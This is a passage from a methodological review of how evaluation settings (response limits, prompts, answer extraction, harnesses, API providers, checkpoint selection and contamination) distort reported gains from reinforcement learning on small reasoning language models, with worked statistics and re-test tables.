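An average does not show how many responses are longer than 8,192 tokens, but it does set a minimum. Let $r$ be the share of longer responses. The longest possible responses have 38,912 tokens, and the others have at most 8,192, so

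$$18{,}013 \le 8{,}192\,(1-r) + 38{,}912\,r$$

which gives $r \ge 0.32$. A limit of 8,192 would therefore cut off at least 32% of the responses. The true share is almost certainly much higher, because the minimum assumes that every response is either exactly 8,192 tokens long or at the maximum. If the lengths followed an exponential distribution, which includes many very short responses, about 63% would be cut off.

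Truncating responses would lower the score by less than the share of responses truncated, because some of them would have been wrong anyway. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses are more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens, and that responses close to the 32,768-token limit are almost always wrong.

With reasoning mode off, the same three models averaged only 5,510 tokens, so an 8,192-token limit would affect them much less. The limit would narrow the gap between the two modes without any change in the models.

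Even 32,768 tokens, the most common limit in the table of 21 models, is no longer enough for every small model. With a limit of 81,920, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 38,096 tokens on the same competitions, and by the same calculation at least 11% of its responses were longer than 32,768 tokens. A limit also allows less text in some languages than in others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the same limit allows about 2.4 times as many words in English as in Greek.

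Raising the response limit eventually stops helping. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The share of truncated responses hardly changed, so most responses that ran past the first limit also ran past the second. A higher limit would therefore have done little for this model, although it would help Qwen3.5-4B.

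A stop sequence can also end a response early. It is a piece of text that makes the software stop generating as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, used a line break as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6 writes a line break near the start of its reasoning, so it never reached an answer. Removing the stop sequence, raising the response limit and stripping out the reasoning before grading increased the model's score by 85.9 points.

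Verma recommends publishing every score with the response limit, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit and the stopping conditions. To choose a limit, a tester raises it on a separate sample of questions until almost no responses are truncated and the score levels off.

### When the model's own context length is the limit

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the prompt and the response. Li and colleagues set the Qwen3 models' context length to 40,960 tokens, which leaves 2,048 for the prompt when the response reaches its limit of 38,912. For MiMo-7B-RL, they set both the context length and the response limit to 32,768, so the longest possible response was shorter than the limit by the length of the prompt.

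The Qwen2.5-Math models have a context of only 4,096 tokens. This is why Oat-Zero and LIMR, both built on these models, have response limits of about 3,000 tokens, and why Hochlehnert and colleagues used 4,096 tokens for this family and 32,768 for the others. A comparison between an RL model built on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek's distilled models therefore involves different response limits, unless someone extends the context.

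Extending it involves changing how the model represents the position of each token. Qwen models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that depends on the position:

$$\text{angle} = m \cdot \theta^{-2i/d}$$

Here $m$ is the token's position, $i$ the index of the pair, $d$ the size of the vector and $\theta$ a constant. Training a model on 4,096 positions does not cover the angles that later positions produce. Raising $\theta$ slows the rotation of nearly all pairs, so later positions get angles closer to those used in training. Another method, linear interpolation, divides every position by a fixed factor.

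Researchers have used several versions of this:

- In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), they raised $\theta$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and the context of two Qwen2.5-Math models from 4,096 to 40,000 tokens.
- In *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the original context but found that it cut off more than 30% of the responses. They then extended the context to 16,384 tokens and allowed responses of up to 8,192.
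- In *InftyThink* (2025), they used linear interpolation with a factor of 8 to take Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After the same training, the extended model scored 1.4 and 4.3 points higher on two tests and 2.3 points lower on a third.

The change affects the model even on problems that fit in the old context. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025), multiplying $\theta$ by 16 lowered the starting model's score on MATH-500 from 81.88% to 65.16% and more than doubled its average response length. After fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, the extended model scored 88.72%, compared with 83.80% for the unextended one.

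Extending a starting model's context makes it a different baseline from the released model, and possibly a much weaker one. If a paper extends the context before RL training and reports the gain over the extended model before RL, part of that gain may only be performance regained after the extension reduced it.

### Prompts and chat templates

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers around each message. A chat template adds these markers to a question, often with a system message of general instructions. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three formats: the question alone, the question in the model's chat template, and the template with added instructions for solving mathematics problems and boxing the final answer. Models did best with the template and the instructions. Scores fell without a template, most of all for models trained to follow instructions.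 Base models, which lack this training, may do better without a template.

A template can also switch a model's reasoning on or off. The three Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 53.5% with reasoning on and 15.8% with it off. The sampling settings also differed slightly between the two modes, but that can hardly explain a 38-point gap.

Running a model in the wrong mode by accident is easy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos once left out the setting that turns reasoning on, and the template turned it off by default. They generated responses without reasoning for four hours on four GPUs and saved them under a file name indicating that reasoning was on. The run didn't crash, and they noticed the mistake only because the model omitted the requested answer line in 1.1% of its responses, compared with 24% in an earlier run of the same model.

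Small details of a prompt's wording can strongly affect individual models. CyberMetric's instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder where the answer should go, and Berriche and colleagues found that four of the ten models mishandled it. Two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid responses once the placeholder was removed.

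Few-shot examples are solved problems that the tester puts before the question to show the model what is wanted. They use up part of the context, which matters for a model limited to 4,096 tokens. Berriche and colleagues tested models on identifying attack techniques, using prompts with no examples, prompts with a few examples and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by a median of 7 points and by up to 40. The grader read only the last line of each response, so a model could name the right techniques in its reasoning and still score nothing.

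### Finding the answer in the response

After a model responds, a program has to find its answer and decide whether it is right. To isolate this step, Verma graded one saved set of GSM8K responses from Qwen3-8B with three different rules. The score was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the response, 87.87% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.59% when it looked for phrases and equals signs.

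A poor scoring rule can affect two models differently, which is worse for a comparison than a uniform error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for the answer on a separate line, but their first scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the mark. On one set of questions, this put their fine-tuned model 29.8 points further ahead of the original than it should have been, because the fine-tuned model wrote less.

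Their scorer also misread Greek numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the scorer read 114.200 as 114.2. It mismarked only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers this way, but a test in English would not have revealed the error.

A tester must also decide what to do with responses that contain no readable answer. One of the audited benchmarks, CTI-Bench, left them out of the total in one task. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and so scored 100%. Its score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%.

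On multiple-choice tests, some harnesses compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option and take the highest, instead of asking it to write an answer. The two methods ranked Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 in opposite orders on RedSage-Bench. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the harness compared probabilities and 45.7% when the model had to write its answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

### Harness defaults

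A harness sets most of these options by default, so readers of a paper that names only the harness have to look them up. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four widely used harnesses on GPQA Diamond. The default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. All four phrased the question differently, and some added a system message.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores from repeated runs of a single setup varied by as much. The choice of prompt and temperature seems to matter little for a strong model on a simple test.

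There is less evidence for small models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models on AIME 2024 with both lighteval and evalchemy, keeping the hardware, sampling settings and seeds the same and averaging over three seeds. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 26.6 with both. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 scored 22.2 with lighteval and 17.7 with evalchemy. They describe gaps between the two frameworks as generally 1 to 2 points, but these two were 0 and 4.5 points.

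The larger gap may still be due to chance. Three runs of 30 questions make 90 responses, so scores of 22.2% and 17.7% correspond to 20 and 16 correct answers. A difference of four answers in 90 could easily arise even if the harness had no effect. Two models and three seeds are too few to determine the size of the effect.

The harness runs the model through a program called an inference engine. Verma cites a survey in which Pape and colleagues (2026) changed only the engine, keeping the weights, prompts, sampling settings, precision and hardware fixed. The GSM8K accuracy of one distilled reasoning model varied by 16.6 points across five engines. Some of this variation came from default settings that a user can correct, and some from numerical differences caused by speed optimisations.

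### Models behind an API

Testers who can't run a large open-weight model themselves often pay a provider to run it. Epoch AI found that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in its tests. It ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or cut-off responses, or applied a lower response limit than they advertised. One provider never received the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons, so the model scored the same at all three levels.

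*AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, The Decoder's summary of the findings, reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This made the gap larger than it would have been under its usual practice of rerunning until no errors remain. But a tester who doesn't check for failed requests would get these low scores and might blame the model.

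The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks includes an extreme example of a response limit distorting a score. SecEval allowed the model five tokens for its answer, but Microsoft's Azure service requires a limit of at least 16 for GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the grader accidentally matched a few of the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

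### How much rankings depend on the whole setup

Berriche and colleagues also tested all of these choices together, using a single harness that standardised nine settings wherever a benchmark allowed it. The settings covered prompting, response generation, grading and how results are combined. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one of the eight benchmarks. On the computer-security part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, the old and new rankings were negatively correlated (−0.47), although that part has only 100 questions.

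The largest errors in the audit come from a few models that failed completely in one setup. Changing how answers were extracted moved the affected models' scores by up to 79.7 points, but by only 1.3 points in the median case. The new harness uses a language model as its judge, which is one defensible choice among several, so its rankings are not necessarily the right ones. The benchmarks all concern cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues expect that faults such as a low response limit may also occur elsewhere, but they did not test this.

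### The smallest set of settings for rerunning a score

Berriche and colleagues checked 72 settings, nine for each benchmark, and found that the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of them. A complete description can be short. The last column below shows what Li and colleagues published for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

| Setting | What a reader needs | Example |
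|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact released checkpoint | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Prompt | Full wording, chat template, system message, reasoning mode and any examples | The model's own template; the problem, then a request to reason step by step and box the answer; no examples |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k and any penalties | 0.6; 0.95; off; none |
| Length | Response limit, context length and any stop sequences | 32,768 and 40,960 tokens |
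| Runs | Responses per question and how they are combined | 8, averaged |
| Software | Engine and harness, with versions | vLLM 0.8.5 |
| Grading | How to find the answer, how to compare it with the reference and what to do if there is none | Last complete boxed expression, compared using the Math-Verify program |

The list leaves out the evaluation seed and GPU type because a reader needs them mainly to reproduce the responses word for word.

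Errors are much easier to find when a paper also reports the share of truncated responses and releases the responses themselves. Readers can then check whether the response limit lowered the score, and they can grade the responses again under another rule. If the limit was too low, the model has to be run again, because the rest of each truncated response was never generated.

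## Re-testing released models under one setup

When a model's weights are public, a tester can get around unstated settings by running the model again. The tester fixes the software, GPU type, prompt, sampling settings, response limit and number of runs, then tests every model in the table under this setup. The starting model needs re-testing too, even though its developer has already published scores for it, because otherwise the reported gain would include any effect of the change in setup.

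### Ten runs for every model

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested more than 30 models in this way. They used cloud machines that anyone can rent, each with one A100 GPU, and lighteval as the harness. Each model answered the AIME and AMC questions with ten seeds and three larger tests with three seeds. The larger tests were MATH-500, Minerva (undergraduate science problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems).

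Nine of the models were trained with RL starting from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The table shows five of the nine. The p-value, calculated from the published means and SDs, is the probability that two equally good models would differ by at least this much by chance.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | p | AIME 2025 | Gain | p |
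|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | +8.3 | 0.005 | 30.3 | +8.0 | 0.002 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | +7.6 | 0.002 | 27.0 | +4.7 | 0.03 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | +6.0 | 0.02 | 24.0 | +1.7 | 0.52 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | +3.3 | 0.19 | 24.0 | +1.7 | 0.43 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | +1.0 | 0.64 | 24.7 | +2.4 | 0.37 |

For DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, the calculation goes as follows. Its ten runs had an SD of 6.6 points, and the starting model's ten runs had an SD of 4.8. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

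$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{6.6^2 + 4.8^2}{10}} \approx 2.6$$

The gain of 8.3 points is 3.2 times its standard error. Welch's t-test, which allows the two SDs to differ, gives a p-value of about 0.005 and a 95% interval for the true gain of 2.8 to 13.8 points. For Open-RS3, the gain is half its standard error of 2.1 points, and the interval runs from −3.4 to 5.4 points. Open-RS3 may well be a few points better than its starting model, but ten runs are too few to tell. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, which is well outside the interval.

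Testing nine models against one baseline also raises the odds that one of them looks better by luck. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by nine, which gives 0.0056. On AIME 2024, FastCuRL passes, DeepScaleR only just passes and STILL-3 fails. On AIME 2025, only DeepScaleR passes. This agrees with Hochlehnert and colleagues, who call DeepScaleR the only one of these models with robust gains across the tests. However, DeepScaleR is only half a point ahead on Minerva.

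Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's pass@k was higher than its starting model's by 9.0 points with one response, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. The starting model could already solve nearly all the same problems given enough attempts, so the training seems mostly to have made it more reliable on them. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR kept more of its lead, which was 2.2 points with ten responses.

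RL on base models gave much larger gains. The table shows MATH-500 scores for four Qwen base models, with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version in the last column.

| Base model | Before RL | After RL | Developer's instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 (Oat-Zero) | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 (LIMR), 76.9 (SimpleRL-Zoo), 79.4 (Oat-Zero) | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 12.0 (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 57.5 |
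| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 (SimpleRL-Zoo), 83.9 (Open Reasoner Zero) | 77.1 |

These gains are far too large to be noise, although only Open Reasoner Zero clearly beat the developer's instruct version. A score of 3.3% on MATH-500 probably means the model rarely wrote its answer in a form the grader could read, so some of the improvement may be in how the model formats its answers.

In an earlier abstract, Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that RL approaches "yield only modest improvements", far below previous claims. The latest abstract makes a narrower claim, which fits the results better because the earlier conclusion holds for RL on the distilled model but not on base models.

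They also conclude that SFT is the more dependable method, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the SFT and RL models had different starting points. The SFT models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, and the best of them reached 53.0% after learning from the solutions of much stronger models. The RL models in the first table started from a model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so they had less to gain.

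### Seven papers with low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers, some of which reported gains from random rewards, a single training problem or no external reward. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than Qwen's official reports or the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues did. In several cases, the corrected starting model scored higher than the RL-trained one. Chandak and colleagues suspect that prompts, answer formats, temperatures and response limits caused the low scores, and they argue that a gain is not evidence of new reasoning ability if better settings could also produce it. Prabhu is also a senior author of the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

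They ran no models and compared only published numbers. They also concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare Qwen's official scores, which come from prompts with a few worked examples, with those of an RL-trained model tested without examples.

The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five reward signals, some of them unrelated to correctness. One rewarded each response at random, half the time. Another rewarded only responses that matched a wrong answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in their setup but 64.3% in the re-test. The papers on two other RL projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, also report about 64%.

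| Reward given for | Reported gain | Score after training | Distance from 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5 | +12.2 |
| A wrong answer | +24.1 | 73.5 | +9.2 |
| Nothing (random) | +21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | +13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

The gain from random rewards shrinks by more than two thirds when measured against the higher starting score, and the model rewarded for boxing its answers scores slightly below the untrained one. All five score below the instruct version's 82.9%.

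However, the last column subtracts a starting score measured in one setup from trained scores measured in another. If the re-test setup gave every version of this model 15 points more, the trained versions would also score 15 points higher and the original gains would stand. The full 15 points can't carry over, because the model trained on correct answers would then score about 93%, ten points above the instruct version. But the true gains could be anywhere between the two columns, and finding them requires running the trained models in the re-test setup as well.

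Shao and colleagues warn in their paper that this model is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt can give it a high starting score. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, addresses the differing baselines and reports that their results hold with several prompts. They also released their code and models, so others can now fill the gap in the comparison. They found that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. This is two points short of the score it reached after 300 steps of training on random rewards. They presumably chose this prompt because it scored well, so part of the 19.4 points may be luck.

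Their explanation for the gains is close to that of their critics. They think RL at this scale brings out abilities the model already had. Before training, about 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, which it wrote but could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. After training, around 90% or more of the answers contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 57.6%. That is about eight of the 21 points gained with random rewards, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

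The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but explains them differently. It shows that clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one response can change the model, can strengthen habits the model already favours even when the reward carries no information. The 2025 paper's advice to test new reward signals on models outside the Qwen family doesn't depend on the size of the starting score. The false rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models.

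The second case is *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem and its answer, repeated to fill each batch, raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average over six tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the same starting model, it scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and averaged 25.0% over the same six tests. Measured from these starting scores, the gains fall from 37.6 to 21.9 points on MATH-500 and from 18.1 to 10.7 points on the six-test average.

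According to the appendix, the starting score was low partly because the training software saved models with 32-bit numbers, whereas the downloaded starting model used 16-bit ones. The starting model scored 36.0% on MATH-500 as downloaded, and 39.6% when the software saved it before any training. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the lower score as the baseline for trained models saved at the higher precision. They say this makes no difference to their conclusions, which is right for a gain of 37 points, but it would matter for a gain of four.

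Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement from some training problems, and from the full training set, may come from the model learning to present its answers properly. Their NeurIPS abstract reports that 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500, and 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained on average, go beyond format correction. They attribute more of the gain to formatting than the comparison with the re-test would require, but a real gain from a single problem remains.

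The same paper also has a case where the corrected starting model outscores the trained one. The group tested DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is short for a model that produces such long reasoning. The columns below show the untrained model's score in their setup, the best score on each test after training on one problem, and the untrained model's score when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

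| Test | Before RL, 8,192 tokens | After RL on one problem, 8,192 tokens | Before RL, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.2 | 39.6 | 52.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| Minerva | 24.3 | 32.4 | 30.5 |

The untrained model with the longer limit beats the trained model on three tests and is within two points of it on the others. Raising the limit therefore improves scores by about as much as most of the reported gain. This doesn't show that training was useless, because the trained model would probably also do better with more tokens.

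### Choosing the best checkpoint

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues re-tested six baselines: the distilled starting model and five RL models built on it. They ran each model once on each of the six tests in lighteval, with the same sampling settings and the same two GPUs. They compared these baselines with their own cheaper counterparts to the five RL models.

However, the group gave its own models more chances to score well than it gave the baselines. It saved checkpoints at regular intervals during each training run, ran all of them through the six tests, and reported the one with the best average in its main results table. Each baseline had only one checkpoint and one attempt.

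To see why this favours the new models, suppose that $n$ checkpoints are all equally good, with a true average of $\mu$, and that each test run adds random noise with an SD of $\sigma$. The expected score of the best one is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

If the noise is normally distributed, the factor $c_n$ is 0 for one checkpoint, about 1.35 for seven, 1.54 for ten and 1.79 for 17. The checkpoint with the best score was probably lucky, and its score includes that luck. Based on the SDs that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, a single run's average over these six tests has an SD of about 1.5 points. Picking the best of 17 equally good checkpoints would therefore add about 2.6 points to the score, and picking the best of seven would add about two.

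Wang, Asilis and colleagues published every checkpoint's scores, so readers can calculate the results under other rules. The table shows the average over the six tests.

| Problem set | Checkpoints | Best | Mean of all | Last | Baseline, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 7 | 48.16 | 45.03 | 44.13 | 44.86 |
| DeepScaleR | 10 | 48.38 | 42.47 | 44.20 | 48.74 |
| Open-RS1 | 11 | 48.56 | 45.34 | 43.42 | 44.47 |
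| Open-RS2 | 17 | 50.60 | 46.01 | 44.72 | 41.60 |
| Open-RS3 | 17 | 49.45 | 45.80 | 45.32 | 46.06 |

The best checkpoint beats the baseline in four of the five cases, and the last checkpoint in one. The mean score across all checkpoints is above the baseline in three cases, by less than a point in two of them. Scores vary widely between checkpoints. The best Open-RS2 checkpoint, from step 450, solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the next one, 50 steps later, solved six.

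The best model averaged 50.60% and the starting model 41.18%, a gain of 9.4 points that can be roughly divided into three parts. Hochlehnert and colleagues' averages for the starting model, combined with Tina's own figure for GPQA, which they did not test, give 44.95%. So about 3.8 points of the gain come from an unlucky run or a less suitable setup for the starting model. Another 4.6 points are the gap between the best checkpoint and the mean of all 17. That leaves about one point, which is probably too pessimistic because the mean includes checkpoints from the first steps of training and from late in the run, when scores were falling.

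Some of the variation between checkpoints is real. The run on the DeepScaleR problems fell from 48.38% to 34.47% in 1,500 steps, far more than noise could explain. Stopping early is therefore a sensible part of training, but the group chose the stopping point using the same tests it then reported. It could have used separate problems to choose, or rerun the chosen checkpoint with new seeds, which would have cost about a dollar at the paper's prices. New seeds would remove the effect of chance in a single run, although a checkpoint that happens to suit these 30 questions would keep that advantage.

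The one-example study uses the same rule on a larger scale. It saved a checkpoint every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps, up to 100 in all, and by default reported the one with the best average on the six tests. The starting model's score involved no such selection.

### Identical settings or each model's best

Wang, Asilis and colleagues gave every model the same settings, while Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. Both groups call their procedure fair, but the two procedures measure different things.

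With identical settings, any difference in score must come from the models or from chance. The tester cannot adjust the settings to favour one model, the test costs less, and anyone can repeat it. But identical settings can still suit some models better than others. A temperature of 0.6 is DeepSeek's recommendation for its own distilled models, and neither a single chat template nor a limit of 32,768 tokens suits every model.

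RL makes this worse. During training, the model writes thousands of responses to one prompt format and gets a reward only when the program can read the answer, so it adapts to that format. If the tester then uses the same format for both models, only the trained model is used to it. This is the main reason Chandak and colleagues argue for giving the starting model its best prompt and sampling settings. If a different prompt closes the gap between the two models, they would say that RL taught the model the format. A model that works well without careful prompting is more useful, and that is a real improvement, but the papers in question claimed better reasoning.

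Tuning also inflates scores, because the best of several settings, like the best checkpoint, owes part of its score to luck. Tuning both models equally doesn't quite cancel this bias, which grows with each model's noise. If temperature made no difference, picking the best of 11 temperatures would still raise the starting model's score by about 2.4 points, as calculated earlier, and the noisier DeepScaleR's by about 3.3, so nearly a point of the gap between them would be an artefact. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise keeping the chosen settings fixed across all tests. This limits the bias, since a setting that scored well by chance on AIME 2024 is no more likely than the others to do so on MATH-500.

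A tester can get most of both benefits by giving every model the same number of tuning tries on problems outside the test, then one final run at the best settings found. Also reporting scores at common settings would show readers how much the results depend on the choice of settings. If the common settings favour the new model and the tuned settings don't, the training has probably changed how the model responds to prompts more than what it can solve.

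The trained model and the baseline should also get the same test budget. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives three reasons to distrust reported gains: unequal test budgets, fewer unanswered questions after training, and contamination. RL can turn a model that used to skip some questions into one that always answers confidently. On a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, this raises the score without any gain in skill, and testing both models under identical settings would not reveal it.

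### Questions the model has already seen

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Re-testing can't remove this problem, because the leaked answers are in the model's weights whichever harness is used. RL may also help a model recall memorised answers that it did not use before, so contamination may raise the trained model's score more than the starting model's and exaggerate the gain from training.

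Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs that the Qwen2.5 models had seen MATH-500, AMC and AIME questions in their web training text, and argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this explains the gains from false rewards. To test the models on questions they could not have seen, they wrote a generator that produces new arithmetic problems of any length. They then trained with correct rewards and with three kinds of false reward (described in the full text, 2025): random rewards, inverted rewards that go to wrong answers, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. On the new problems, only correct rewards improved the model beyond its original ability.

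The result fits contamination, but it also fits Shao and colleagues' explanation. Long arithmetic may use fewer hidden abilities than competition problems do, leaving false rewards nothing to bring out. Llama's failure to benefit from false rewards is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to Shao and colleagues' view, attributing the conflicting findings to how well a model is already suited to the task.

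Tests written after a model's training are a more direct check. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary RL. LIMR, trained from the same base model, gained ten points on AIME 2024 and lost about one on AIME 2025. Some of this could be a difference in difficulty, since a model that starts at 8.7% has few problems it could learn to solve.

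Other attempts to find or rule out leaked questions are less convincing. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats every question that the model got wrong before false-reward training and right afterwards as leaked, and looks for the layers that produce the change. But a question can also go from wrong to right by chance, or because the model now boxes its answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its experiments are unaffected by leaks because none of its training sets are on the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. Such a list can't rule out copies on ordinary web pages, and even if the training sets didn't leak, the test questions could have.

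Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that RL on a benchmark's official training problems gives almost the same score as RL directly on its test problems. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore not distinguish a model trained on the test problems from one trained on similar problems.

Contamination is a weaker explanation for the gains on the distilled model. DeepScaleR's training problems include AIME questions only up to 2023, and its lead over the starting model is about as large on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024.

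## Retraining a model whose weights were not released

An outsider who wants a new score for a model with no public weights or API has to retrain it. That means fixing every choice in the training recipe, from the starting weights to the checkpoint that counts as final, and few papers state them all.

An outsider can fill in a missing value in four ways. Only asking the authors can recover the original value, so it should come first, and the retrainer should publish the answer so that others can use it. Using the default of the training framework (the software that runs the training) is free and easy to repeat, but the framework's developers may have chosen that value for a very different model. Copying a value from a related paper gives one that worked on something similar. Searching over several values gives the baseline the best chance of performing well, but each value requires another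 training run. At *Tina*'s price of up to $84 a run, trying three learning rates with three values of one other setting would cost up to about $750.

The table lists a reasonable substitute for each detail if the authors can't supply it.

| Missing detail | Substitute | Risk to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The public release of the named model, with any changes that related papers make to it | The gain starts from a different score |
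| Training data | A public set of similar problems | The result tests the method but not the original model |
| Reward check | A public grading program | Training rewards different answers |
| Algorithm options | Framework defaults, then a small search | The defaults may suit one type of model and not another |
| Responses per question | The number in a related paper | With fewer responses, the model learns from fewer hard questions |
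| Training response limit | The limit in a related paper, raised if it truncates many responses | A tight limit trains the model to be brief |
| Learning rate | A search over a few values | A poor value makes the baseline look weak |
| Number of steps | Train until the score on separate problems levels off | Stopping early penalises slow methods |
| Final checkpoint | The last one, or the best on separate problems | Choosing by test score inflates the result |

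### Starting weights and data

Papers nearly always name the starting model, but the name may not be enough to reproduce the training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As published, these methods first raise the model's context length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens and its RoPE constant $\theta$ from 10,000 to 40,000. Anyone retraining one of the resulting models has to make the same changes.

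Missing data is harder to replace. The best-known attempt is Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, which began in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI had published the weights and a description of the training, but not the training code or data, so the project had to find its own settings and build its own training set.

Hugging Face began by checking its test setup, and within a week it had re-tested DeepSeek's distilled models on MATH-500. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 94.2% (DeepSeek reported 93.9%), the 7-billion one 91.8% (92.8%) and the 1.5-billion one 81.6% (83.9%). The last gap is too large to be sampling noise, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for this model on MATH-500, and they measured 84.9% in their own setup. The setups must therefore differ in some way that affects scores. A retrained copy of the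 1.5-billion model tested in Hugging Face's setup should be compared with 81.6%, because comparing it with 83.9% would make it look about two points too weak.

Hugging Face also guessed the number of responses per question. According to the model card for *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, DeepSeek's report gave a range of 4 to 64 without saying which test used which number. Hugging Face chose 64 for AIME 2024, 8 for GPQA Diamond and 4 for MATH-500. DeepSeek's paper now gives 64, 64 and 16. Using fewer responses on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 makes those scores noisier but does not bias them.

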